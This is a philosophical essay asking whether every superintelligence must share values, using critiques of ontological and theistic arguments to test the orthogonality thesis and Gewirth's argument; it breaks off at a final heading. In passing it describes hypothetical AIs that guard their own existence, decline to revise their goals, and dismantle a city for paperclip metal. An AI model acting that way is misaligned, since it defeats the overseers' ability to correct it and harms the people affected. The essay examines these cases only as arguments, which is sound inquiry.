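# Must every superintelligence share certain values? The a priori arguments tested by theology's objections

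## What would it mean for all advanced minds to share values?

A superintelligence is an agent that far exceeds humans at prediction, planning and solving problems. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how much anyone could know in advance about what such an agent would want. Some think it could have almost any goals, so whoever builds one should be careful about which goals it ends up with. Others think that intelligence brings certain values with it, and that a mind far above the human level would have to be benevolent, respect the rights of others, or at least keep its agreements. Several arguments for this more hopeful view start from a description of an advanced agent and deduce what any such agent must be like, without relying on experiments or studies of existing machines.

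Theologians have reasoned this way for more than nine hundred years, arguing from the idea of a greatest possible being to the conclusions that it exists and is good. Their critics have worked out in some detail where such arguments go wrong, and we can use the same criticisms to test arguments about superintelligence. But "all advanced minds share values" can mean several things, and some are much easier to defend than others.

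### Intelligence and final goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) gave the usual name and form to the view that a superintelligence could want almost anything. According to his orthogonality thesis, an agent could in principle combine more or less any level of intelligence with more or less any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles. If intelligence is one axis of a graph and goals are the other, the thesis is that nearly every point on the graph corresponds to a possible agent. His examples include an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and another that wants as many paperclips as possible.

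A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to reach another goal, as when most adults file a tax return to avoid trouble. The same thing can be a final goal for one agent and an instrumental goal for another. People mostly want to stay alive for its own sake, while a paperclip-maker might guard its existence just as carefully because it can't make paperclips if it is destroyed. So two agents can behave alike and want different things. The orthogonality thesis concerns only final goals, and Bostrom expects agents with very different final goals to pursue many of the same means.

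The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong defends the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence* but says it is false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. He also excludes goals so complex that the agent would need twenty years each time it checked what its goal was. These exceptions give little reason to hope for shared values, since they rule out only a few odd goals and the sand-counter is still possible.

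The claim that every superintelligence must share certain values depends largely on what "intelligence" means. Bostrom uses the word narrowly, for skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. To show what this leaves out, he borrows an imaginary man from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone. Yet he would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday.

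He makes no factual mistake. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one in pain, and that Tuesday is only a calendar convention. Parfit still concludes that the man's pattern of concern is irrational, because the fact that agony will fall on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.

Bostrom takes no side on whether that verdict is right. He argues that the man could still be brilliant in the narrow sense, because he could be very good at planning. He could forecast his medical needs years ahead and negotiate skilfully with surgeons to have his operations on Tuesdays. So a proof about fully rational agents would not automatically apply to intelligent ones. Even if someone showed that every fully rational agent cares about other people, a superintelligence that was not fully rational might not care at all. Bostrom prefers the narrow sense because he wants to predict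 what powerful systems would do, and a system can be very powerful without meeting a philosopher's standard of rationality.

### Knowing by reasoning alone, and what "must" means

A claim is a priori if a person can know it by reasoning alone, without observing the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge* roughly describes the reasons for believing such a claim as those that come from merely understanding it or thinking about it. For example, anyone who understands the words can see that all bachelors are unmarried, but they would have to look up whether American bachelors pay tax at a different rate from married men. The entry's candidates for a priori belief include some moral claims, such as that torturing children for fun is wrong. If such claims can be known a priori, a powerful reasoner might reach at least some moral truths with very little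 experience of the world. But a priori reasoning can also go wrong. Philosophers have held on a priori grounds that every event has a cause, and many physicists now believe that some subatomic events are random.

Whether a claim is necessary is a separate question from how anyone knows it. Most people believe that events could have gone differently. A species that survived might have died out, for example. Philosophers use the term "possible world" for each complete way things could have been. In the standard account, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds*, a claim is necessary if it is true in every possible world, and possible if it is true in at least one.

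The same entry gives the example of John, whose only pets are two dogs. All of John's dogs are mammals, and so are all of his pets, but only the claim about the dogs is necessary, because John could have kept a canary. Similarly, the prediction that every superintelligence anyone ever builds will be kind could come true through luck or good engineering. That would not make it true that every superintelligence must be kind.

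A truth can be necessary without being knowable a priori, that is, by reasoning alone. Many philosophers think that water is necessarily H2O, for example, though chemists had to discover it. So someone could in principle establish by experiment that intelligence necessarily brings certain values with it. The arguments that resemble theology are more ambitious, since their defenders try to show by reasoning alone that advanced agents must have certain values.

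### Four convergence claims

A convergence claim, in its full-strength form, is the claim that every sufficiently advanced agent has certain values or behaves in certain ways. People also use the language of convergence for weaker claims. Four versions are worth keeping apart:

1. All advanced agents must share some final goals. One argument for this is that any superintelligence would know the moral truth, and that nobody can know it without caring about it.
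2. All advanced agents must share some behaviours. Armstrong mentions an argument that goes back to the philosopher Alan Gewirth, on which every agent must act in accordance with other agents' rights to freedom and well-being.
3. Most advanced agents will tend to share some goals or behaviours. Bostrom's prediction that agents with a wide range of final goals will probably seek resources is of this type.
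4. Only advanced agents of a certain kind will share them. For instance, agents that want to make deals, and can inspect one another's goals, might adopt the keeping of promises as a final goal in order to win trust.

A single counterexample refutes either claim about what all advanced agents must share. It only has to be possible, because "must" covers every way things could have been. One possible superintelligence that cares only about counting sand therefore refutes the claim that all of them must care about morality. Refuting the claim about behaviour takes a possible superintelligence that violates others' freedom, and the sand-counter might respect everybody's freedom while it counts. So the orthogonality thesis, if true, rules out any substantial final goal that all advanced agents must share, but leaves open the possibility of shared behaviour.

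Armstrong tries to show how much the word "must" commits a person to. If there is even one ordinary goal that no highly intelligent agent could have, then a society with a million years and enormous resources would fail to design an efficient agent with that goal, and evolution could never produce one. He finds these claims extraordinarily strong. They are, but a believer in necessary convergence can accept them, since even a million years would not let a society draw a triangle with four angles. The believer still has to give a reason to think the sand-counting superintelligence is impossible in the same way.

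A single counterexample doesn't refute a claim about what most agents will tend to do. The philosopher Peter Railton, for example, has suggested that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to evidence may depend on each other, so that systems would usually pick up moral abilities as they became highly intelligent. Dung points out in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that this is strictly compatible with the orthogonality thesis. Railton's suggestion would still matter a great deal if true, because people worried about dangerous AI care about what is likely as well as what is possible. But a claim about most agents is hard to establish by reasoning alone, because there is no obvious way to count possible minds, and which ones come to exist will depend on how people build and train them.

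A counterexample to a claim about a certain kind of agent has to be an agent of that kind. This is reasonable, but the claim can become empty if its defender keeps narrowing the kind until no counterexample could qualify. Parfit noticed a similar move in theories of rationality. A theorist can insist that nobody who thinks clearly would have bizarre desires, and then refuse to count anyone who has them as thinking clearly. No counterexample is then possible, but only because of how the theorist has defined clear thinking.

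### Anselm's argument and the triangle

An ontological argument is an argument that God exists which starts only from the concept of God. Anselm of Canterbury gave the first and most famous one in his *Proslogion* of 1078. He thought of God as "that than which nothing greater can be conceived", or, more briefly, the greatest conceivable being. Slightly condensed from the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Arguments*, his reasoning runs:

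1. Even a person who denies that God exists understands the words "the greatest conceivable being".
2. Whatever a person understands exists in that person's understanding, so the greatest conceivable being exists at least there.
3. If it existed only there, one could conceive of it as existing in reality too, and that would be greater.
4. One would then be conceiving of something greater than the greatest conceivable being, which is impossible.
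5. So the greatest conceivable being exists in reality as well.

Few philosophers accept this. There is fairly wide agreement, even among theists, that no known ontological argument gives an unbeliever good reason to change their mind. Bertrand Russell remarked that it is harder to say exactly what is wrong with the argument, and the long effort to do so has produced unusually precise objections.

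The likeness to convergence arguments lies in the method. Anselm begins with a description of something at the top of a scale and works out what it must be like. Later versions build in its character as well: the philosopher Alvin Plantinga's "maximally great" being is all-powerful, all-knowing and morally perfect. A defender of convergence begins with an agent at or near the top of a scale of intelligence or rationality and works out, in much the same way, what it must value. (The fit is not exact. A superintelligence far exceeds humans, which is a good deal less than being the greatest agent possible, and a conclusion about an ideal agent may not carry over to it.)

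The main difference is that Anselm concludes that God exists, while a convergence claim is conditional: if there were an advanced agent, it would have certain values. Kant used a triangle in *Critique of Pure Reason* to explain why this matters. It is a contradiction to suppose that there is a triangle and deny that it has three angles, but not to suppose that there is no triangle, and so no angles. Kant thought the same of God. "God is omnipotent" may be a necessary truth about what God would be like, but someone who denies that there is a God denies the omnipotence too, so there is no contradiction. In the same way, if God by definition has every perfection, and existence is a perfection, it follows only that God by definition has existence, which an atheist can accept while still denying that there is a God.

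That gap is a serious problem for a theologian but not for a defender of convergence, who claims only that any superintelligence would share certain values if it existed. Whether one ever will exist is an engineering question. Kant objected that existence adds nothing to the concept of a thing, so a hundred real coins contain no more than a hundred possible ones. His objection therefore doesn't affect convergence arguments.

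Those arguments need values to follow from intelligence as strictly as a triangle's angles follow from what a triangle is. Bostrom's definition of intelligence doesn't mention final goals, so anyone who wants to derive values from it has to add a premise, perhaps about moral knowledge or about what it takes to be an agent. Four objections from theology bear on premises like these.

A parody argument has the same form as the original and equally good premises, but an unacceptable or rival conclusion. Anselm's contemporary Gaunilo, for example, used Anselm's reasoning to "prove" that a perfect island exists. Many later ontological arguments depend on a possibility premise, that a necessary being is at least possible. Critics answer that it seems just as possible for there to be no such being, which by the same logic would prove that there is none. Some arguments lead to modal collapse, the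 result that every truth is necessary and nothing could have been otherwise. The best-known case is the logician Kurt Gödel's ontological argument. A word such as "perfect" can also contain hidden premises, so that the conclusion follows only because the word's definition already includes it.

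## Would a mind that knew moral truth act on it?

One way to connect intelligence with final goals is through moral knowledge. A superintelligence would know more physics and mathematics than any human, so presumably it would know more about right and wrong too, and people who really understand that cruelty is wrong don't usually go on being cruel. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström considered this argument in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019). Slightly expanded from the summary by Dung, it has four premises and a conclusion:

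1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them.
2. It is possible to know which ones they are.
3. A superintelligence would know them.
4. Whoever sincerely judges an act right has some motivation to do it.
5. So a superintelligence would have some motivation to do what is right.

Premise 1 is moral realism. Premise 2 rejects moral scepticism, the view that nobody can know which moral claims are true. Premise 4 is motivational internalism, which externalists reject. They think a person can sincerely judge an act right and have no motivation at all to do it.

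If the premises are necessary truths, every possible superintelligence must care to some degree about doing right, so none could care only about counting sand. Häggström was more cautious. He raised moral realism as one of four difficulties for Bostrom's way of predicting what an AI would want, and he thought the criticisms were far from conclusive.

### Can one be both a realist and an internalist?

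Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the largest survey of professional philosophers, to show that the premises are reasonably popular. Among metaethicists, who study what morality is, about 65% accept or lean towards moral realism and 26% towards anti-realism. About 41% favour internalism and 45% externalism. The survey had no question on moral scepticism, which plays only a minor role in current debates.

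But the argument requires both realism and internalism, and we can't tell from the percentages for two separate questions how many people hold both views. The share could be anywhere from 7%, the smallest possible overlap between groups of 65% and 41%, to 41%. If the answers were independent, it would be about 27%. Dung warns that realist philosophers seem more likely than others to be externalists, so the real figure is probably lower.

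The tension between the two views has a lot to do with the Humean theory of motivation, named after David Hume. According to this theory, beliefs alone never motivate anyone, and it always takes some desire as well. The belief that there is water in the kitchen will get a thirsty person out of a chair, but someone who isn't thirsty can have the same belief and stay put. A Humean thinks that moral beliefs work in the same way. The belief that it is right to help a stranger will move people who want to do what is right, or who care about strangers, and nobody else. This leads to a conflict between three claims:

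- Moral judgements are beliefs.
- Moral judgements can motivate people without help from a separate desire.
- Beliefs can't motivate anyone without help from a separate desire.

At most two of these claims can be true. A realist who finds the Humean theory convincing will probably give up the second and become an externalist. Someone who is sure that moral judgements motivate by themselves may give up the first and hold that such judgements express attitudes or commitments. The argument from moral knowledge depends on the first claim, because knowledge is a kind of belief, and on the second, to get from knowledge to motivation. So it works only if the Humean theory is false.

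### From intelligence to moral knowledge

Premise 3 appeals to many people because intelligence and moral insight seem to go together in humans. In a short summary of his paper, Dung repeats the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great twentieth-century scientists and intellectuals supported the Nazis. Werner Heisenberg is perhaps the most striking exception. Most outstanding researchers left Germany and Austria and spoke out against Hitler, unlike much of the population.

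This is weak evidence about superintelligence. Many of those researchers were Jewish or had Jewish relatives, and the regime had thrown them out of their jobs, so they didn't need exceptional insight to see what was wrong with it. They had also grown up among other people and had ordinary human sympathies, which a machine might lack.

A better argument for the premise is an analogy between ethics and mathematics. We expect a superintelligence to know calculus, and if a good enough reasoner can also discover moral truths, it would be odd for a superintelligence to find all the mathematical truths and miss the moral ones. But mathematical mistakes tend to interfere with planning, because they lead to contradictions or to practical failures such as collapsed bridges, and moral mistakes need not do so. Parfit's man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays doesn't contradict himself, and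 his plans work. A mind could keep improving at prediction and planning without encountering anything that would correct a false moral belief.

Still, a superintelligence that dealt with people would have good reason to learn their moral views, because that would help it predict them. Dung is willing to suppose that it would give the best answers to moral questions and write the best ethics papers, and his objections are to later steps in the argument.

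A forum post called *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* makes a version of the argument with "likely" in place of "must". According to the post, intelligent agents tend to have true beliefs, and so tend to have true moral beliefs. Believing that something is wrong is a strong motive for not doing it, so superintelligent agents will very likely be moral. Because this version allows exceptions, a single intelligent psychopath doesn't refute it.

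It has a different weakness, because tendencies don't always combine. Nearly all NBA players are adults, and nearly all adults are unable to dunk a basketball, but most NBA players can dunk because they are unusual adults in the relevant respect. Similarly, nearly all our evidence about how moral beliefs affect behaviour comes from humans, and a superintelligence might respond to its moral beliefs very differently. One reader of the post objected that its premises give only the direction of an effect, not its size or whether something else outweighs it, so "very likely" is too strong a conclusion.

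People also might not welcome a superintelligence that acted on moral truth. Another reader pointed out that if people are badly wrong about morality, the correct moral beliefs could look nearly arbitrary to them. Dung allows that, in an extreme case, human extinction could be morally good, and says that people probably ought not to resist it in that case. Most people who hope a superintelligence would be moral presumably have something closer to ordinary decency in mind.

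### Swinburne on omniscience and perfect freedom

Theologians had already used the same argument about God. They have to explain why an all-knowing and all-powerful creator should be good, when it might have been indifferent or cruel. The British philosopher Richard Swinburne answers that goodness isn't an extra attribute at all, because it follows from knowledge and freedom. Bowen (2012), in *Swinburne on the Perfect Goodness of God*, worked out a numbered version in correspondence with Swinburne, who called it a very good formulation. In shortened form:

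1. An omniscient person knows which of the available actions is best, which are merely good and which are bad.
2. A perfectly free person does whatever it believes is best, if it can, and never does what it believes is bad.
3. So a person who is both omniscient and perfectly free always does the best action and never a bad one.

(The full version has clauses for cases where there is no best action. If stars are good things, for example, then however many God creates, it would have been better to create more. A perfectly good being then simply does something good.)

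Swinburne defends the second premise in *God's Moral Goodness* (2022). He thinks that believing an action is good means having some motivation to do it, and that believing one action is better than another means having more motivation to do the better one. Humans often fail to do what they believe is best because they also have inclinations that they didn't choose and that don't come from reason. Someone may believe that she ought to visit a sick friend but stay at home because she is tired. If she had no tiredness, laziness or fear, her belief would be the only thing moving her and she would go. Swinburne's God has no such inclinations, so its beliefs about what is best always decide what it does.

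Swinburne holds that an omniscient and perfectly free being is good as a matter of logical necessity, and this step resembles the argument about superintelligence. Unlike Anselm, he thinks reasoning alone cannot prove that a perfect being exists, and his case for God's existence rests on probability.

A superintelligence resembles Swinburne's God most closely in knowledge, but the two differ in freedom. A being that is perfectly free in Swinburne's sense has no brute preferences, which are preferences that don't come from recognising a reason. Wilson argues in *Murphy's Anselmian theism and the problem of evil* that each reason motivates such a being in proportion to its strength, but that even one brute preference can make a being's total motivation differ from what the reasons support. A superintelligence that wants paperclips for no further reason has a brute preference, so Swinburne's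 argument can't be used to predict what it will do.

Some critics suggest that God has brute preferences, such as a liking for humans over other rational creatures that would be just as good. Swinburne (2023), in *Response to Papers Critiquing "God's Moral Goodness"*, objects that this only moves the arbitrariness from God's choices into God's nature. He adds that it makes the hypothesis that there is a God less simple, and so less probable. These objections don't show that an AI would lack brute preferences, because its goals depend on how people build and train it, and nothing guarantees that the process will produce the simplest possible mind.

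Dung thinks a superintelligence could probably get rid of its brute preferences once it saw that they had no rational basis, but would have no motive to do so. If all it wants is paperclips, changing that goal will usually mean fewer paperclips. He compares it to a footballer who wants his own team to win. Judged by that desire, losing it would be bad, since he might then join the other side.

People do sometimes change their final goals after thinking about them, as Dung acknowledges. He replies that a machine's goal might be more like the human need for food and oxygen, which nobody reasons themselves out of, or that machines may differ from people in this respect. But the footballer argument depends on the assumption that only an agent's existing goals can motivate it. That is very close to the Humean theory, which anyone who accepts the argument from moral knowledge has already rejected.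 On their view, discovering that paperclips are worthless would itself give an agent a new motive. So the argument about changing goals can't settle the matter, and internalism needs a separate answer.

### Forrest's god without a character

In *Replying to the anti-God challenge* (2011), the philosopher Peter Forrest answers critics such as Stephen Law, who argues that belief in a perfectly good god is hardly more reasonable than belief in a perfectly evil one. Forrest accepts that we have no more reason to think God has a benevolent character than a malevolent one. But he suggests that God may have no character or desires at all, and would do good anyway.

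Collins (2018), in *The evil-god challenge*, reconstructs Forrest's argument that an all-knowing god would do good simply because it knew what was good. Forrest's central thesis, which he calls axiarchism, is that some acts have better consequences than others independently of any mind, and that judging an act to be best directly motivates an agent to do it, without needing a desire to do whatever is best. The exception is weakness of will, which Forrest attributes to details of the human condition that wouldn't apply to God.

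On an obvious rival thesis, judging an act to be the worst directly motivates an agent to do it. Forrest rejects this because people who knowingly do wrong feel their moral judgement pulling against the temptation. If the thesis were true, both would pull the same way.

Forrest concludes that God is probably good. On his account, God is good if internalism is true, while a good god and an evil god are equally likely if externalism is true. Let *p* be the probability that internalism is true. Leaving indifferent gods aside, the probability that God is good is *p* + (1 − *p*)/2. He argues that internalism is at least as likely as externalism because a god that needs no desires is simpler. That makes *p* at least a half, so the probability that God is good is at least three quarters.

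The same calculation comes out worse for a superintelligence, because good and evil are far from its only options. It might care about sand or paperclips, so the chance of good values under externalism could be much lower than a half. If that chance were one in ten, and *p* were still a half, the total would be 55%. Fifty of those 55 percentage points come from the case where internalism is true, which is assumed to guarantee good behaviour.

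Collins also objects that the evidence from temptation shows at most how moral judgements affect typical people. Forrest himself says that God's motivation is fundamentally different from ours, since humans have desires and a character and God has neither. It is therefore odd for him to treat human experience as a guide to God. This objection is at least as strong for a superintelligence, which could have a different history and structure from any human mind.

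The Humean theory, that beliefs never motivate without a desire, creates a further problem for Forrest. If it is true, a god with no desires would know everything but never act. To act, the god would need some desire, and its knowledge wouldn't determine which one. Forrest therefore needs the Humean theory to be false, for the same reason that the argument about superintelligence does.

### Weaver on a mind that could never care

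Christopher Weaver relies on a weaker connection between morality and motivation. In *Evilism, moral rationalism, and reasons internalism* (2015), he argues that an all-knowing, all-powerful and essentially evil being is impossible. "Essentially" means that it would be evil in every possible world in which it existed. As Collins presents it, the argument is roughly this:

1. A supremely evil god would be essentially evil, because a being that could have been good is less evil than one that couldn't.
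2. Such a god would know its moral duties.
3. Anyone who knows their duties has good reasons to fulfil them. (This is moral rationalism.)
4. Anyone who has a good reason to do something could be motivated to do it. (This is Weaver's form of reasons internalism.)
5. So the god could be motivated to do its duty, and it isn't essentially evil after all.

Weaver thinks there could be an amoral sociopath, a person who knows what is right and doesn't care, so he includes the word "could" in premise 4 to allow for one. This makes the premise easier to accept but the argument less useful to anyone worried about superintelligence. A machine that cares only about paperclips may be like the sociopath. Its builders could have given it other goals, so there is a possible world in which it cares about its duties. All of Weaver's premises can therefore be true even if the machine turns the actual world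 into paperclips.

"Could be motivated" is also ambiguous. Suppose a lie would spare a friend embarrassment, but honesty matters more. There is a good reason to tell the lie, so by premise 4 any agent could be motivated to tell it, including a perfectly good god. If "motivated" means motivated enough to act, then in some possible world this god tells a lie it shouldn't. An essentially good god would then be as impossible as an essentially evil one, which is not a result a theist wants.

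If being motivated means only feeling some pull, the good god can feel the pull of the lie and still always tell the truth. But then an evil god could feel the pull of duty and always resist it. It might fall a little short of the greatest conceivable evil, but it would do its victims just as much harm.

To get the result he wants, Weaver has to restrict premise 4 to decisive reasons, the ones that win after everything is weighed. He holds that sinister reasons are never decisive. If duties are always decisive, the good god remains possible and the evil god doesn't. But the argument then depends mostly on moral rationalism, which implies that anyone who knowingly acts wrongly is irrational. Collins considers this simpler argument stronger than Weaver's own, though he thinks an opponent could just as easily assume that wrongness is a reason to act. Even if the simpler argument succeeds, it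 covers only fully rational agents, and a superintelligence needn't be one.

Collins questions the first premise too. He draws on A. A. Howsepian's point that refraining from something requires the ability to do it. An oak tree doesn't refrain from eating sandwiches, because it can't eat them. So a god who could do good but always refrains may be worse than one who can't do good, in which case a supremely evil god needn't be essentially evil.

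After these replies, Collins concedes that Forrest and Weaver may have found a modest asymmetry in favour of a good god. That seems right. If moral knowledge can motivate by itself, it presumably motivates doing good, and there is no comparable reason to think that knowing an act is wrong motivates anyone to do it. Even a slight motivation would decide what a mind did if it had no other motives, but it would matter much less if the mind already wanted something else very badly.

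### The expert who doesn't care

A standard externalist argument against internalism is that there seem to be amoralists, who understand morality very well but have no motivation to act on it. Dung's example is someone who could be a professor of moral philosophy, writing excellent papers and giving good advice, while being completely unmoved by any of it. Some psychopaths may be real amoralists.

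Internalists usually accept that there could be such a professor, but deny that she sincerely judges that she ought to do anything. R. M. Hare suggested that people like her use "ought" in inverted commas, to mean roughly what others call obligatory. Other internalists say that she hasn't fully mastered moral language. She would be a bit like a person with no sense of taste who has learned from critics which wines to call superb. He may get every wine right, but it would be odd to say that he finds them superb.

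Dung uses this reply to defend the orthogonality thesis. If internalism is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement, it doesn't predict that knowledge will change anyone's motives. Even the strongest internalism allows that a superintelligence could say "killing is wrong" and then, without hesitation, turn everyone into paperclips. It implies only that the machine's statement wasn't a sincere moral judgement.

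The word "volunteer" works in a similar way. By definition, volunteers are willing. An army can't make reluctant people willing by listing them as volunteers, because the list would be wrong. If making a moral judgement requires motivation, then a mind without that motivation isn't making moral judgements, however much it knows about ethics.

This exposes a problem in the original argument. Premise 3 is that a superintelligence would know the moral truths. If that means it could tell right acts from wrong ones and explain the difference, the premise is plausible, but an amoralist can do the same, and premise 4 doesn't apply. If it means that the superintelligence would make sincere moral judgements in the internalist's sense, premise 4 applies, but premise 3 then assumes that the superintelligence already has moral motivation, which intelligence alone gives us no reason to believe.

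This kind of internalism is compatible with the Humean theory, since the motivation that a sincere judgement requires could come from a desire the agent already has. But this further weakens the argument from moral knowledge, because whether a superintelligence had that desire would again depend on how people made it.

Swinburne's argument is better protected than Häggström's because it concerns an omniscient God. Swinburne too connects belief and motivation through concepts, since he thinks nobody could have the concept of moral goodness unless believing an act good inclined them to do it. If only a being with that concept can grasp some truths, an omniscient God must have the concept, and therefore the motivation that comes with it. A superintelligence needn't know everything, and it isn't clear that a mind with no genuine moral concepts would be worse at prediction or planning. It could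 still work out what people believe about morality and how they would react to a broken promise.

Bostrom gives much the same answer in a passage that appears in *The domain of orthogonality*. Even if anyone who fully understood the moral facts would have to act on them, an agent might be superb at choosing means to its ends and still lack the ability to understand those facts fully. Someone who disagrees has to show that lacking this ability would also make the agent worse at planning. Railton's link between moral and non-moral learning would help show this, but it is an empirical hypothesis that reasoning alone can't establish.

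Dung's reply doesn't refute every kind of internalist. Some believe that understanding a moral truth produces a new motive in any mind, as Forrest's thesis implies. If they are right, a machine that began with no interest in morality would acquire one by learning enough. This is a bold claim, and the amoralist is a counterexample unless every amoralist has failed to understand something. Defenders can insist that this is so, but they then need a way to identify the failure other than the lack of motivation. Otherwise they are making the move that Parfit complained about in theories of rationality.

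### Some motivation, or enough?

The argument from moral knowledge concludes only that every superintelligence would have some motivation to do right. That motivation might be too weak to affect what it did. A smoker may sincerely judge that she should quit, have some motivation to quit, and still light another cigarette. People who find the argument reassuring are usually thinking of the stronger conclusion that a superintelligence would actually do right.

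The forum post distinguishes two views in a footnote. On the stronger view, an ideally rational agent has a decisive reason not to adopt a goal it judges wrong. On the weaker view, a sufficiently rational agent has some motivation not to do what it judges wrong, but other motives could outweigh it. The post adopts the weaker view and concedes that this doesn't guarantee good behaviour, even in a perfectly rational and intelligent agent.

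Many internalists don't claim even that much. Dung describes a conditional internalism, on which moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal, or who are rational in practical matters. We have no particular reason to expect a superintelligence to be psychologically normal. Many internalists also think that other things can defeat moral motivation, as depression or exhaustion seems to in humans. Bostrom points out that an agent could have a standing desire strong enough to override any motivation its beliefs produce, so the orthogonality thesis could be true even if the Humean theory were false.

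A machine that cared a little about morality and enormously about making paperclips might treat people gently whenever this didn't interfere with production. It would still take apart a city for the metal, even though it would satisfy the argument's conclusion.

So the argument depends mostly on premise 4, which has to be much stronger than it looks. Even if there are moral truths and a superintelligence knows them better than anyone, to conclude that it would act morally we would still need to show that moral understanding motivates any mind that has it, and that this motive outweighs whatever else the mind wants. Swinburne meets the second requirement by describing a being that wants nothing else. A superintelligence would almost certainly want something else, because people would have built it to do a job.

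## Does being an agent commit a mind to certain values?

Some philosophers try to derive values from agency, without first assuming that there are moral truths for a superintelligence to discover. Constitutivism is the view that some norms follow from what it is to be an agent, much as some rules follow from what it is to play chess. Someone who moves a rook diagonally whenever it suits her isn't playing chess. If acting has rules like this, anyone who acts is already committed to them, and no agent can coherently reject them. A superintelligence would make plans and carry them out, so it seems to be an agent, and the rules should apply to it too.

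### From acting to claiming rights

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth made a famous argument of this kind in *Reason and Morality* (1978). He started from the bare fact that a person acts for a purpose and tried to show that this person must accept everyone's right to freedom and well-being. In a version adapted from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*, the agent reasons as follows:

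1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. So I regard that purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose, so I must regard them as necessary goods.
4. So I must hold that other people ought not to interfere with my freedom and well-being. In other words, I must claim a right to them.
5. My only ground for claiming this right is that I am an agent with purposes.
6. So I must accept that every agent has the same right.

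"Good" in step 2 means only "worth achieving by the agent's own standards", so a burglar regards a burglary as good. Freedom is control over one's own behaviour, which violence, deception or addiction can take away. Well-being covers life and health, protection from harms such as theft and broken promises, and things that expand a person's abilities, such as education.

Gewirth argues that any agent who denies that people have rights contradicts something it must believe in order to act at all. His conclusion is only about what agents must accept, and he doesn't argue that people have rights because they are agents.

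The first three steps are fairly plausible, even for a machine, since a sand-counter can't count if someone destroys it or locks it up. Most critics object to step 4, which moves from "I need this" to "others ought not to interfere with it". Gewirth defends this step by supposing the opposite, and Pomona College's *Gewirth's Argument* (2019) sets out his proof line by line. If it is false that others ought to leave my freedom and well-being alone, then they may take them away, so it is permissible for me to lack them. This contradicts my earlier claim that I must have them.

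This is a contradiction only if "must" means the same thing throughout. A thief who says "I must have the key" means that he can't open the safe without it. He can add, without contradicting himself, that the owner may keep it from him. For a contradiction, Gewirth needs "I must have freedom" to mean that it would be wrong for anyone to take it, but the first three steps show only that the agent can't succeed without it.

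The philosopher Bernard Williams also rejected step 4. Beyleveld sets out his reasons in *Williams' False Dilemma* and then tries to answer them. Williams accepted that if being an agent were enough to give one person a right, it would be enough for everyone. But he thought that an agent needn't claim a right at all. I can want others not to interfere with me without laying down any rule about what they may do. If wanting something committed me to claiming a right to it, I would also have to claim a right to succeed in all my particular projects. And my reasons for protecting my freedom needn't be reasons for anyone else.

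Gewirth replied that the right in step 4 is only "prudential", meaning that an agent claims it on the basis of its own needs. But he also held that such a right imposes duties on other people, and it is hard to see why it would. If two people bid for the same house, each can see that the other has the same kind of reason to want it without having to think that the other ought to stop bidding.

Beyleveld offers a different defence, using two agents called Albert and Brenda. Albert can't think of himself as the particular agent he is without recognising that he is an agent. He must therefore accept that he ought to defend his freedom and well-being, because of properties that Brenda also has. Beyleveld concludes that each must defend both agents' freedom and well-being. This helps answer Williams's complaint that arguments of this type apply only to an imaginary being who is a rational agent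 and nothing else. But Albert can grant that Brenda has as much reason to defend herself as he has to defend himself, and still see no reason to defend her. A paperclip-maker could likewise understand why people resist it and keep making paperclips.

### A proof that a computer can check

In *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof* (2018), Fuenmayor and Benzmüller put the argument into Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant. A proof assistant is a program that checks that each step of a proof follows, once someone has written the definitions, premises and steps in a formal language. In 2019 they added a proof of a stronger conclusion, that from every agent's point of view, every agent has a right to its freedom and well-being. They report in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019) that a standard laptop can verify the whole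 proof in under a second.

They also used a program called Nitpick to check that the premises don't contradict one another. It found an imaginary situation, with one individual and two possible worlds, in which all the premises are true. Finally, they confirmed Gewirth's claim that the step from "I" to "every agent" is pure logic. They used the philosopher David Kaplan's notion of validity, on which a sentence is valid if it is true whoever says it, as "I am here now" is.

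But the proof goes through only with some premises that Gewirth hadn't stated. In plain English, the main ones are:

- Whatever is an agent from one point of view is an agent from every point of view.
- If something is possible, and an agent regards it as good simply because of what it is to be an agent, then it ought to happen.
- If something ought to happen, then it ought to be possible.
- Someone interferes with a thing exactly when that thing is not possible.

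The premise about what ought to happen is the step from "I need this" to "ought" that Williams rejected. In the notes to the proof file, *Theory GewirthArgument*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller call it the weakest premise they had found that would make the proof work. It is still very strong because it applies to all agents, so anyone who accepts it has already agreed that what *other* agents necessarily value ought to happen. The step from "I" to "every agent" therefore requires only logic. An egoist would accept the premise only for her own case, if at all.

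The premise about interference is odd too. If an earthquake made my well-being impossible, it would follow that some individual had interfered with it.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe the issues they found and fixed as minor, and say that they aren't trying to defend Gewirth's theory. That is reasonable, since their purpose was to show that computers can handle complicated ethical arguments. But a valid proof shows only that the conclusion is true if the premises are. "All fish can sing, and trout are fish, so trout can sing" is also valid. Consistency doesn't help much, because a false story can be consistent. Computer-checked versions of Gödel's ontological argument have the same limitation. The formal version is most useful for showing exactly what a person has to believe to accept Gewirth's conclusion.

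### Would a contradiction stop a machine?

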